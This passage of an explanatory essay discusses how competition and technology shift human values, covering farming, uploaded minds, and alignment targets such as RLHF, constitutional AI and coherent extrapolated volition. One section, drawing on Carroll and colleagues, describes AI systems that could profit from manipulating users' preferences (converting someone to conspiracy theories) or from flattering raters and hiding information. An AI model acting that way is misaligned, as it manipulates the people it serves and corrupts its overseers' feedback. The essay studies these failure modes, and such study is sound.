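- They also chose which two of three things belonged together, such as a rabbit and a carrot (because rabbits eat carrots) or a rabbit and a cat (because both are animals). Rice farmers chose more pairs of the first kind, but this difference was significant only after adjusting for things like age and their mothers' education.

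Hardly anyone on these farms chose between rice and wheat, so sorting is less of a problem in this study than in the other two, where plough-using societies chose the plough and patient families could choose fertile land. The study also shows that a difference can appear within a lifetime. Because of water shortages, the rice farm has rotated about a third of its farmers to dry crops each year, and those farmers gave much the same answers as their neighbours. The difference seems to come from the community rather than from what each person planted that year.

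The study has its own weaknesses. It compared only two farms, so any other difference between them could explain the results. The researchers relied on the farms' division leaders to find volunteers. People who disliked depending on their neighbours may have left the rice farm over the years, so the results could reflect selection. The tests also don't measure values directly. Pairing a rabbit with a carrot shows a habit of thought, and only the test about business deals comes close to measuring what people care about. The plough study measured values more directly, but the cause was harder to establish.

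### Change without a decision, and whether it was a loss

The evidence makes it likely that ways of producing food have changed human values, and nobody seems to have intended it. Farmers took up the plough to grow barley, not to change beliefs about women. Ben Garfinkel, in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, similarly argues that no one decided farming would replace foraging, or that slavery and stricter hierarchies would follow. Garfinkel thinks no generation really chooses the future as long as competition is strong or culture drifts at random.

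In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel added that the shift to farming wasn't caused by people becoming less egalitarian or keener on slavery. Their values did change, but to a significant degree because of economic and technological changes. Garfinkel guessed that without those changes, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Another commenter countered that for centuries, far more people have been vegetarian in India than in southern China, although the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such cultural differences can matter a great deal and last a long time, but expected technology to explain more over thousands of years.

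The change may not have been a loss. Few people today would give up medicine, books and cities to go back to foraging, and most would be horrified by a one-in-ten chance of a violent death. Their approval isn't decisive, because farming and industry shaped the values they judge by, just as the work pill shaped Bea's. But a forager's disapproval wouldn't be decisive either, since foragers would have hated kings but might not have felt the lack of peace in their own lives.

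People today also reject much of what farming brought. Like foragers, they object to hereditary rulers, and they disagree with both foragers and farmers about the authority of men over women. So descendants don't always approve of what they inherit, although Morris could reply that the use of fossil fuels has changed the values they judge by.

Garfinkel distinguishes whether an outcome is worse from whether people had less freedom to choose it. People had little freedom to choose the changes farming brought, but whether the outcome was worse depends on the change. The belief that women belong at home shut half the population out of most public life, and it outlasted the work that gave rise to it. Patience helps people get many of the things they want, whatever those are. Greater loyalty to friends is good for the friends, but in Ningxia it came with harsher treatment of strangers.

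## Uploaded minds under unrestricted competition

The farmers in the earlier example needed about 920 years to grow from 1% of a region's people to a majority. Minds that ran on computers could do it in months, because anyone with a spare computer could copy them. Uploading is the hypothetical process of making such a mind from a human brain. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes one method, in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices, and software turns the scans into a map of the neurons and their connections. A computer then runs a model of that network. If the model were good enough, the upload would have the person's memories and behave as that person would. Nobody has uploaded a human, and people disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. But uploading is a useful limiting case because it removes most of what slows value drift in people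 with bodies. Employers might even be able to edit an upload's mind to suit the job.

### Why copying speeds up selection and lowers wages

Suppose one upload in 1,000 lives only for work. It spends nothing on leisure and puts its earnings into making copies, so its kind doubles every week, while the others double every two weeks. After 20 weeks, half of all uploads live only for work. After 40 weeks, they outnumber the rest by about a thousand to one, although no individual upload's values have changed. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less, since a copy is an adult from the start.

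Copying also lowers wages. Suppose an upload of Ana costs €120 a week to run and can earn €1,000 a week as a translator. Each further copy then brings in a profit of €880, so people keep making copies until the price of translation falls and most of the profit disappears. If some uploads will work 120 hours a week, they can cover their running costs at €1 an hour. At that wage, a copy of Ana that takes four hours off for choir practice earns €116, which is too little to keep it running.

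Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. Bostrom points out that this depended on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them. A government that guaranteed every upload an income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt. Even colonising space at the speed of light wouldn't prevent this, because the number of uploads could grow exponentially, which is faster than the territory could expand.

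Refusing to work for such wages would achieve little, since copies of one willing person could fill every vacancy. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, one commenter thought it would be easy to find people willing to be copied with almost no assurances, for example because they didn't regard the copies as themselves. The argument also assumes that uploads don't organise to avoid competing with one another. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Robin Hanson's book on uploads for Econlib in 2016, quotes a passage in which Hanson states both assumptions.

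### Bostrom's two scenarios

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads start to buy in mental functions. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module has no need to know arithmetic. It goes on to rent a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and they gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and extremely sophisticated economy that contains no conscious being, so that nobody is there to enjoy it. (Someone who lets an AI assistant decide things for them has taken a small step in this direction, but can still go back.)

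Each step can look worthwhile. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, imagines giving up a millionth of the features he cares about to double his amount of all the others. Almost anyone would accept that trade, and would probably accept the next one too. But the process may stop early. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case the most efficient bundle of abilities could be about the size of a human mind.

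In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not help uploads do the same. Uploads might spread best by doing non-stop, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

People do many apparently useless things to impress others. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and wit or dancing may show similar things about a person. This gives some reason for hope, because uploads might keep some of these habits if they also needed to advertise their qualities. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve what we value. Animals often use displays to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect their minds, much as banks ask borrowers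 for financial statements instead of judging their wealth by their watches. And the displays that survived might be worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and an interest in things like play. They could lose to their rivals in two senses: they might run out of resources and die out, or a million of them might live comfortably forever while the rest of the population grew to trillions and took nearly everything else. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources their rivals took could have supported many more good lives. Someone who cares only about how existing people fare might be content with it.

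### The case for a single coordinating power

It would be hard to prevent uploads that care only about spreading from arising, because some people alive today would give up all leisure if it let them make more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore proposes changing the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that live well. Leaving this to the market might not work, because more powerful rivals could take the property of people who live well, or those people's descendants could come to want other things. And if a million people wanted good lives to continue in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay.

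A country that introduced such taxes alone would fall behind countries that didn't, and might drop them as soon as it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

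Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He claims that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will turn out well, and that if the default outcomes are bad, only worldwide coordination can prevent them. He also warns that a singleton might become a permanent, global tyranny, so it doesn't follow that anyone should try to build one now.

### Hanson's economy of copies

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) starts from similar economics but expects a more human society of uploads, which Hanson calls "ems", short for "emulations". Wages would fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware once there were 1,000 scanned people to copy and 1,000 useful edits to their minds. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson said that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". They might work 12 hours a day in beautiful virtual offices, without hunger, pain or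 illness. Typical ems would think 1,000 times as fast as we do, so they would experience thousands of years in the year or two for which Hanson is willing to make predictions.

Ems can spend almost all their time working and still remember a life of leisure. Hanson's *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. Every day, a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job, and only one copy continued to the next day. Together the copies worked 2,000 hours a day, and the surviving copy had at most 22 hours off, so the plumber spent about 99% of the total time working.

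Because ems (uploaded minds) would be poor, Hanson expects them to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, as farmers did. Employers would reinforce these values by copying the most productive people, who Hanson thinks tend to be religious and hard-working. Hanson also thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to redesign, so editing might weaken an em's interest in art, sex or parenting but probably wouldn't remove a major human capacity.

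In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan objects that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson bases his forecast that ems will tend to be married and religious on what productive people are like today, which may be a poor guide to such extreme selection. About 8,000 people share any one-in-a-million trait, far more than the few hundred who would be copied. If employers wanted people who had never minded going without free evenings, they could probably find enough of them.

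Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), expects the editing of uploaded minds to go much further than Hanson does. A simulated stimulant could act on one small part of the brain, with no body to harm. If it damaged the mind, the employer could restore a backup. An em whose thoughts wandered while drafting a contract would get a bigger dose. Employers might also control their workers' reward centres directly. Alexander thinks such workers would differ little from machines.

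Hanson thinks most em lives are worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier, and asks readers to consider the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. Alexander accepts that ems might be very happy but answers that people may defend their own values even if those values are provincial. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes this view to the usual forager fondness for leisure.

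How strongly an em's contentment suggests that its life is good depends on where the contentment came from. If someone loved work all their life and then agreed to be copied, the copies' approval is fairly good evidence that their lives are good, and better evidence than Bea's approval of the work pill. The approval of copies whose employer edited them until they stopped complaining is no better evidence than Bea's. Neither kind of approval is evidence about whether the world has lost something by having so few people of other kinds.

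Hanson presents the scenario as a forecast of what would happen if people did little to avoid it, not as a recommendation. In the scenario, uploading arrives while other AI is less than halfway to human abilities. AI software has improved far faster than the scenario assumes, so an age of ems now seems unlikely to come first. Hanson told Info-Tech that emulations are much easier to predict than other kinds of AI, which is still a good reason to study them.

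### Whether agents with good values have a disadvantage

Recent arguments are mostly about AI systems, which are at least as easy to copy as uploads. *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates two problems. The first resembles the promotion game, in which Bea and Carl would both prefer that neither of them enhanced, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help agents make and keep such agreements. The second, harder problem arises if some agents have an advantage because of what they want.

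The "strategy-stealing assumption", which Carlsmith traces to Christiano, implies that good values need not be a handicap. A kinder agent can copy whatever a ruthless one does to gain resources, and then spend those resources differently. An upload of Ana could work as hard as anyone for a century and then sing for the next thousand years. On this view, agents with almost any goals could compete equally well, so competition wouldn't select for values.

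The plan fails if the competition never ends, because whenever Ana stops to sing, her rivals keep working. She also has to check that her copies still want to sing after a century of translation. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't mind value drift don't need to do this. Suppose Ana and a rival who doesn't care what his copies want start with the same number of copies, and the checks put her another 2% behind him in each generation. After 100 generations, she will have only 13% as many copies as he does.

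McCluskey sees a similar danger in the tiny amount of resources needed to store whatever makes a mind value fun, but is fairly optimistic because global agreements are easier to keep when obeying them requires little sacrifice. McCluskey also thinks minds could enjoy constant work without losing much of what matters.

Carlsmith worries most about "locusts", the talk's term for agents that want to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an agent that wanted only to make paper clips would refuse, since it would have nothing left to make them from. An agreement to avoid waste would not appeal to locusts, because they want to waste resources. One reader replied that defenders in space would probably be able to hold off attackers, with a probability of 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose only about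 20% of the future's value.

Carlsmith is much less sure that defenders would win, and concludes that the best futures probably require strict limits on competition, despite the risk that whoever enforces them will become oppressive. He also admits that locusts are a convenient choice of opponent. If nobody builds or becomes one, the problem is much smaller.

### Whether competition favours cooperation

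The AI researcher Beren Millidge was more hopeful in a keynote in December 2025. Humans evolved friendship, curiosity, play and anger at cheats under severe competition. Millidge argues that competition favoured these traits because cooperative groups defeat individuals who don't cooperate, and groups need such feelings to hold together. Competition can also sustain variety. Plankton compete fiercely in much the same water, yet there are a great many species, partly because when one becomes common, others benefit from specialising in countering it.

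The promotion game shows how cooperation can pay if it is repeated. Suppose Bea and Carl both abstain for as long as the other does, and enhance for ever once either breaks the agreement. If the chance of another round is always *d*, abstaining is worth 50/(1 − *d*) to each of them. Breaking the agreement brings 80 now and 30 in every later round, a total of 80 + 30*d*/(1 − *d*). Abstaining is at least as good when

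50 ≥ 80(1 − *d*) + 30*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.6.

So two rivals who are likely enough to meet again can resist the pressure without any authority over them.

Millidge lists other conditions for cooperation, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, good memories, and too little computing power to work out the best moment to cheat. Copying threatens several of these. An em that will last only an hour has no later dealings in which cooperation could be repaid, although Hanson expects the copies of one person to share a reputation, which would restore part of the incentive. Copying is a more serious threat to equal power. One commenter compared an AI system that gains more chips to a zombie horde, because it can fill them with copies of itself and doesn't need allies. Millidge accepts that very unequal power would make cooperation less valuable, but points out that an agent stronger than any single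 rival may still be weaker than all of them together.

The same commenter distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is currently useful. A clever agent that was friendly only for that reason would betray its friends as soon as betrayal became more useful. Another commenter noted that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Someone defending the talk conceded that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that the resulting cooperation needn't include humans. Bostrom may therefore be right that competition could eliminate what we value, even if Millidge is right that it often rewards cooperative behaviour.

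If competition doesn't preserve good values by itself, somebody has to limit it. McCluskey thinks this requires agreement on what to protect, a way to measure it, and a cheap way to detect cheating. Countries managed this with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but have done less well with carbon emissions. Among uploads, inspectors might need access to almost every computer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested treating a person and all their copies as one citizen, with one vote and a fixed income, so that anyone who made more copies would have to support them. Others replied that efficient groups might still rob or outmanoeuvre the rest unless a single authority protected everyone, and that authority would be a singleton.

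### What applies to people with bodies

Births would change human populations far more slowly than copying would change uploaded ones. If one person in 1,000 lived only for work, and such people had 10% more surviving children than everyone else, who all inherited this trait, they would need about 2,200 years to become the majority. Such people might not have more children than others. Bostrom cites a study in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Selection in the workplace is faster, as at Ana's agency, but it changes who holds the jobs. Everyone else continues to exist and can vote.

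The fall in wages doesn't depend on uploading, because companies can copy AI software as easily as they could copy an upload. Human pay faces the same pressure in any job that software can do alone. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive in almost every job, but that human values can still matter if AI systems work on people's behalf. People would then resemble the retired humans in Hanson's forecast, whose total wealth grows while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Those who own nothing but their ability to work would need support from others.

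Bostrom's argument that a lone country can't protect good lives applies only partly to human societies. The European Union has limited working hours for decades, despite competing with the United States, which has no such limit. Human societies have been able to make such choices while competing, at least so far, because a country that falls slightly behind doesn't disappear within months.

Uploads would have one safeguard that people lack. Bostrom suggests that before changing itself, an upload could make a copy with the authority to reverse the change if the copy thought it was for the worse. If Bea were an upload, a copy made before she took the work pill could judge what it had done to her. As a human, she can only list beforehand what she would hate to lose, and she may no longer care about those things when she reads the list five years later.

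Uploading would also make it harder to say whose values an AI system should serve. Hanson thinks giving every uploaded mind one vote would work badly. Someone who made a million copies of themselves would get a million votes. An AI system that tried to satisfy as many individuals as possible would favour that person's values for the same reason, even if no biological person's values had changed.

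## What happens to AI alignment when human values shift

In the promotion game, the burden of enhancing subtracts 20 from Bea's payoff and 20 from Carl's. Suppose that after some years on the enhancer they come to enjoy the extra work, so that enhancing adds 10 to each payoff instead. Each still has an even chance of a promotion worth 100, and each now puts their expected payoff at 50 + 10 = 60.

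| | By their old values | By their new values |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both enhance | 30 each | 60 each |

Their firm asks an AI system whether everyone should enhance. A system that serves the old values will advise against it, because by those values enhancement would leave each worker 20 worse off. A system that serves the workers' later satisfaction will recommend it, because each would end up 10 better off. The two systems can give opposite advice even if they have the same facts, including how the enhancer will change people.

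Whatever Carl does, enhancing leaves Bea 30 better off by her old values and 60 better off by her new ones, so an assistant that works only for her should tell her to enhance, whichever values it uses. In this game, the choice between old and new values affects the advice only if the system advises both rivals or someone with power over both, such as a firm, a trade union or a government.

### Instructions and learned preferences

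A system that follows its user's current instructions will keep Bea's Sundays free if she asks, and fill them five years later if she asks for that instead. It gains nothing by changing her, but it also does nothing about the competition that changes her. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that a model can serve its user's intent faithfully and still do harm when users compete. In their example, a model that helps a political party win votes develops campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. Bea's and Carl's assistants could likewise obey perfectly while making the competition between them worse.

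Freezing the instructions would let people restrict their own later choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If it refuses, her earlier wishes override her current ones, even though she may have thought carefully before changing her mind. A waiting period might be a reasonable compromise for Alice, since a craving will often pass within a week, but it would do little for Bea, whose change took five years and lasted.

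Developers also train systems on learned preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the system to produce answers that this model scores highly. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the comparisons usually come from a small group of paid workers, and that tracing how any one comparison affected the system's behaviour is very hard. If the workers' values shift, the next system's behaviour will probably shift too, and the developers may not notice.

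An enhancer could also help people rate answers. Suppose raters score advice about the enhancer using the numbers in the table, and the system learns the average. It will favour universal enhancement once more than two-thirds of the scores reflect the new values. If enhanced raters score one and a half times as many answers as the others, the system reaches that threshold when just over four in seven raters are enhanced, because four enhanced raters produce six scores in the time the other three produce three.

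A system could instead learn from what people do. But Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and the promotion game is a clear example. Bea enhances if she loves the extra work, and she also enhances if she hates it, because she is afraid of losing to Carl. A system that only watched her choices couldn't tell whether her values had changed.

AI systems need new data because people's preferences change, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers. Someone may at first want social media to entertain them and later decide to protect their mental health by clicking less, and their feed then has to change. Stopping data collection would keep learned preferences from drifting, but the system could no longer adapt to such changes. Stopping would also preserve existing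 errors. If Bea comes off the enhancer and wants her Sundays back, a system that stopped learning while she was on it will keep booking her. McKinlay and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether a system still fits the people it serves, though they say it isn't clear how often.

### Written principles

Written principles look more stable, because their wording stays the same even if everyone in Bea's firm enhances. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a model uses the list to judge which of two answers is better. These comparisons replace many that human raters would have made.

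The same principles may be applied differently as human values shift. In one project, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for an AI, and Klingefjord and colleagues quote one under which it should "promote self motivation". A model might apply this by helping Bea start her tax return. If it had been trained mostly on text by people who loved the enhancer, it might recommend the enhancer to her instead. As a historical example of such a change, McKinlay and colleagues mention that people still understand honour, but few now think an insult to it calls for a duel.

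Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objected to written principles for a different reason. People who propose a handful of moral principles for AI rarely ask what happens if they chose the wrong ones. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a list of ten commandments leaves most of them out, and a powerful system might take away people's liberty to keep them safe because nobody had put liberty on the list. Freezing the list would make any mistakes in it permanent, which would be harmful even if human values never changed.

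Allowing amendments avoids that problem, but then someone has to decide who may vote on them. If the enhanced majority can amend the list, the list will follow their new values. A rule could require separate majorities among people who enhance and people who don't, but this would let a few abstainers block changes that might be good.

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a target that might handle this better. A chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when they face a particular choice, and writes each person's answer on a "values card". Other people then say which of two cards is wiser for that situation. Their answers form a "moral graph" that links each value to the ones people consider wiser. The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89% felt that the process had represented them well,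 and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values that came from relevant experience, such as having sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest without anyone deciding in advance who counted as an expert.

The enhancer's users are the people with relevant experience of it. Their ratings are helpful if they have learned something, but if the enhancer makes any user rate devotion to work as wiser, the graph will only record that effect. Former users' ratings would be better evidence, provided that enough people have stopped using it.

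### Idealised values

Yudkowsky proposed aiming a very powerful AI system at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The idea distinguishes a decision from the desire behind it. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed together. It would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't.

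Extrapolation handles some kinds of drift well. If Bea took the enhancer because she wrongly believed that it wore off, extrapolating her wishes would correct the mistake. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also sincerely wishes to become someone who doesn't hate. The system would follow that wish and discount the hatred. It might likewise discount a love of overtime that Bea wished she didn't have.

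But Bea may not wish that. Before she enhances, she might hope to become someone who worries less about work and sees more of her sister. Five years later, she might hope to need even less sleep. Yudkowsky would count only the desires that people would want the system to count, and after enhancing, Bea would want it to count her love of work. The extrapolation starts from the people alive when someone runs it, so it might give a different answer if the population had already enhanced. The two answers could still converge if enhanced people would reject their new values on learning how they had acquired them, but nobody knows whether they would.

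Changes in how many people hold particular values raise a similar problem. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if 80% of people had selfish extrapolated wishes and 20% cared about kindness. He accepts that the majority might really exclude the minority from the process, but he refuses to adjust the design to prevent it, because programmers who steered the result towards their own values would be taking over the world. The programmers could still switch the system off before it became irrevocable. If competition had already produced a population in which 80% of people lived only for work, the extrapolation would start from that population.

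One could avoid this by extrapolating only once, from people who had never enhanced themselves, and keeping the result permanently. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even many abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was worth it. Extrapolating their values, instead of just asking them, might have corrected the prejudice. But the programmers would have had to get the extrapolation method right on the first attempt, so Yudkowsky intended the system as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself.

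### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically. At each step, the world is in some state *s* and the person is in a "cognitive state" *θ*, which includes everything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI system takes an action, which may change both *s* and *θ*. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, so the same action can score well under one and badly under another. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The promotion game is normatively ambiguous because abstaining is best for the pair by the old values and enhancing is best by the new ones.

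To decide what the system should do, someone has to choose which *θ* to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. Suppose Bea and Carl work for 20 years, the enhancer changes their values after five years, and the system can make both enhance throughout or both abstain throughout. Without the system, competition would lead both to enhance. Abstaining always scores 50 × 20 = 1,000 for each.

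| Objective | Values that score each year | What the system favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people hold that year | Enhancing, by 1,050 to 1,000 |
| Final reward | Those people hold at the end | Enhancing, by 1,200 to 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Those people hold at the start | Abstaining, by 1,000 to 600 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have held that year without the system | Enhancing, by 1,050 to 1,000 |
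| Constrained real-time reward | Those people hold that year, but the system may not alter how values develop | Enhancing, because it may not stop a change that would happen anyway |
| Myopic reward | Those people hold now, looking one step ahead | Abstaining, unless their values have already changed |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Whatever that set favours |
| ParetoUD | Every set people could come to hold; the system acts only if none of them would prefer inaction | Leaving things as they are |

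Real-time reward sounds fair, because each year's self judges that year. But it can make changing people profitable. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores 100. From the third step onwards, converting him pays. The enhancer works more slowly. Over *n* years, with *n* greater than five, enhancing scores

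30 × 5 + 60(*n* − 5),

which exceeds 50*n* when *n* is above 15. A system that planned ten years ahead would advise against it, and one that planned 20 years ahead would promote it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change. If people would score higher on average after the change than they ever could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. They think that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time are pursuing something close to real-time reward.

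Final reward gives a system even more licence to change people, because their earlier preferences don't count. It appeals because people often judge their lives better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues liken it to standard training from human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then score well by flattering the rater or hiding information. A system trained this way on reviews from enhanced workers would have the same kind of incentive to recommend the enhancer that Bob's system has to recommend conspiracy theories.

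Initial reward removes that temptation but can prevent welcome change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served his starting values would encourage those habits even if he would later have come to question them. If the starting values already reflect a bad change, the system preserves it, so freezing the values of an already enhanced workforce would keep it enhanced.

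Serving someone's old values can also require changing the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it despite his protests. Similarly, a young lawyer who dreams of making partner, whatever it takes, could later be kept on an enhancer they hate because their earlier self would have insisted on it.

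Two of the objectives are meant to avoid this by using a baseline of how people would have developed without the system. This works badly when competition changes people's values. Even if Bea never enhanced, natural shifts reward would score her later years by the values that the race with Carl would have given her. The constrained version would even forbid the system to help Bea and Carl agree not to enhance, because their agreement would alter the course of their values. The baseline could instead be a world without competition, but somebody would have to decide what people's values would have been in that world.

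Myopic reward stops a system from planning to change people for a later benefit. The system can still favour changes that bring immediate reward, as clickbait does, and it follows any drift that other forces cause. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Such a reward is only as good as the values someone picks. Picking those values is the hard part, and a system that serves them may still lead people away from them, as in Derek's case.

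The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". The system may change people's values, but only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values they could come to hold. If competition has already led Bea and Carl to enhance, the system can make the enhancer safer, which is better by both their old and new values, but it can't help them stop, because that would be worse by their new values. If neither has started, it can't recommend the enhancer, because that would be worse by their old values. ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight and often permits only inaction, which here means leaving the outcome to competition.

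Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either settle for very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are meant to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Their model also cannot directly express a preference about one's own preferences, such as Bea's wish not to become someone who forgets her sister. Adding such wishes would help a system tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, though the enhancer could alter the wishes too. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, without a theory of how to do it.

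### Choosing for a self with other values

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this problem in the lives of individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She considers experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change the standards by which they judge the experience. Becoming a parent may be one. Someone deciding beforehand can't simply ask which option they will like better, because the standards they will judge by depend on which option they choose. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. That question suits a curious volunteer better than Bea, who would enhance only to keep up with Carl.

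Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's selves at different times somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of what they value. If Bea gives her enhanced self a weight of *w* and her present self the rest, universal enhancement scores

30(1 − *w*) + 60*w* = 30 + 30*w*,

which beats 50 when *w* is above two-thirds. If the weights match the number of years that each self will last, the enhanced self gets 15 out of 20, or 0.75, and wins. If Bea also counts the ten years she has already worked with her old values, the enhanced self gets 15 out of 30, or 0.5, and loses. The verdict depends on whether her past has a claim on her future, which is one of the questions Pettigrew takes up.

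Averaging at least makes the choice explicit, and a system could show Bea how its advice changes with *w*. But weighting by time favours whichever change lasts longest, so a permanent enhancer would have an advantage over one that wears off. Averaging also requires a common scale, on which 10 points of pleasure in overtime for the later Bea balance 10 points of money for the present one, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

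Blackford (2021) writes in *Destiny and Desire* that people probably have no alternative to choosing by the values they hold now. Most people's values already include some openness to change, so they needn't cling to them. A medical student, for example, expects training to change their priorities and wants it to. But the student can watch doctors at work, while the first people to enhance themselves far beyond the human range would have no such examples. Blackford compares them to travellers who leave home to find themselves, and recommends starting with moderate enhancements and taking stock before each further step.

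Later users of the work pill could observe earlier users. The earlier users' praise would be weak evidence, for the same reasons Bea's approval was, but their behaviour would still be informative. Bea could see that colleagues who started three years ago no longer visit their families. Blackford also assumes that people value their current bonds and mutual sympathy, and says that enhancement shouldn't undermine them. The imagined pill would fail that test at the first stop, provided that somebody checked before most of the people checking were taking it.

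### Whether drift needs preventing

Value drift may be too ordinary to be worth fighting. Each generation cares about somewhat different things from the last, and over thousands of years the differences become enormous. Selection alone would keep values changing. A government could stop this permanently only by controlling culture, upbringing and technology everywhere, and that could easily be worse than the drift.

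Blackford observes that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have blocked changes that most people now welcome, such as the loss of many sexual taboos and many old reasons for going to war. As with farming, we judge those changes by values they helped to produce. The argument is still a reason to be modest about our own values, some of which our descendants may be right to drop.

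When values drift in the ordinary way, there are usually still people around who remember the old values and can argue for them, as a grandmother can with her 20-year-old grandchild. A cognitive enhancer that changed a whole workforce's values in five years would leave few people to argue for the old ones. Ordinary drift has also usually happened without powerful systems that learn what people currently want and help them get more of it. If such a system starts to recommend the enhancer once two-thirds of people like it, the remaining third will face pressure from its recommendations as well as from their rivals.

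Whoever controls advanced AI might also be able to stop human values from changing, particularly if most people no longer had economic or military power of their own. They would then be choosing to allow any drift that occurred. They could reasonably allow a great deal of it, since people whose values couldn't change could never correct mistakes in those values. But they couldn't justify every change by saying that values have always changed, just as a government that could prevent a flood couldn't justify allowing it by saying that rivers have always flooded.

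A less drastic policy would leave people's values alone and protect their ability to change them again. For the enhancer, that might mean ensuring that users can stop taking it without losing their jobs, and asking them what they want after it wears off. This policy has the same problem as Bea's right to go home at five, because users may not really be able to stop if the pill has removed their wish to.

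### Letting AI systems compete while people deliberate

Christiano's 2021 proposal addresses the source of the pressure by separating competition from deliberation and leaving the competing to aligned AI systems. Bea and Carl could agree to stop competing for a while, but a pause across a whole society would have to cover economic development as well as war, since either could give someone a lasting advantage. Under the proposal, the AI systems would earn money, fight wars if necessary and keep their owners safe. Once people had worked out what they wanted, they would tell their systems how to use the resources the systems had gained.

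The systems would have to wait for the answer without shaping it. This is itself a demanding alignment target, because the people giving instructions at the end may differ from those who started. Christiano accepts that change but wants it to come from people's own thinking, at a pace they can manage. He pictures many people still living recognisable lives. People would alter themselves cautiously, a piece at a time, and would not hurry just because they could make a human much smarter.

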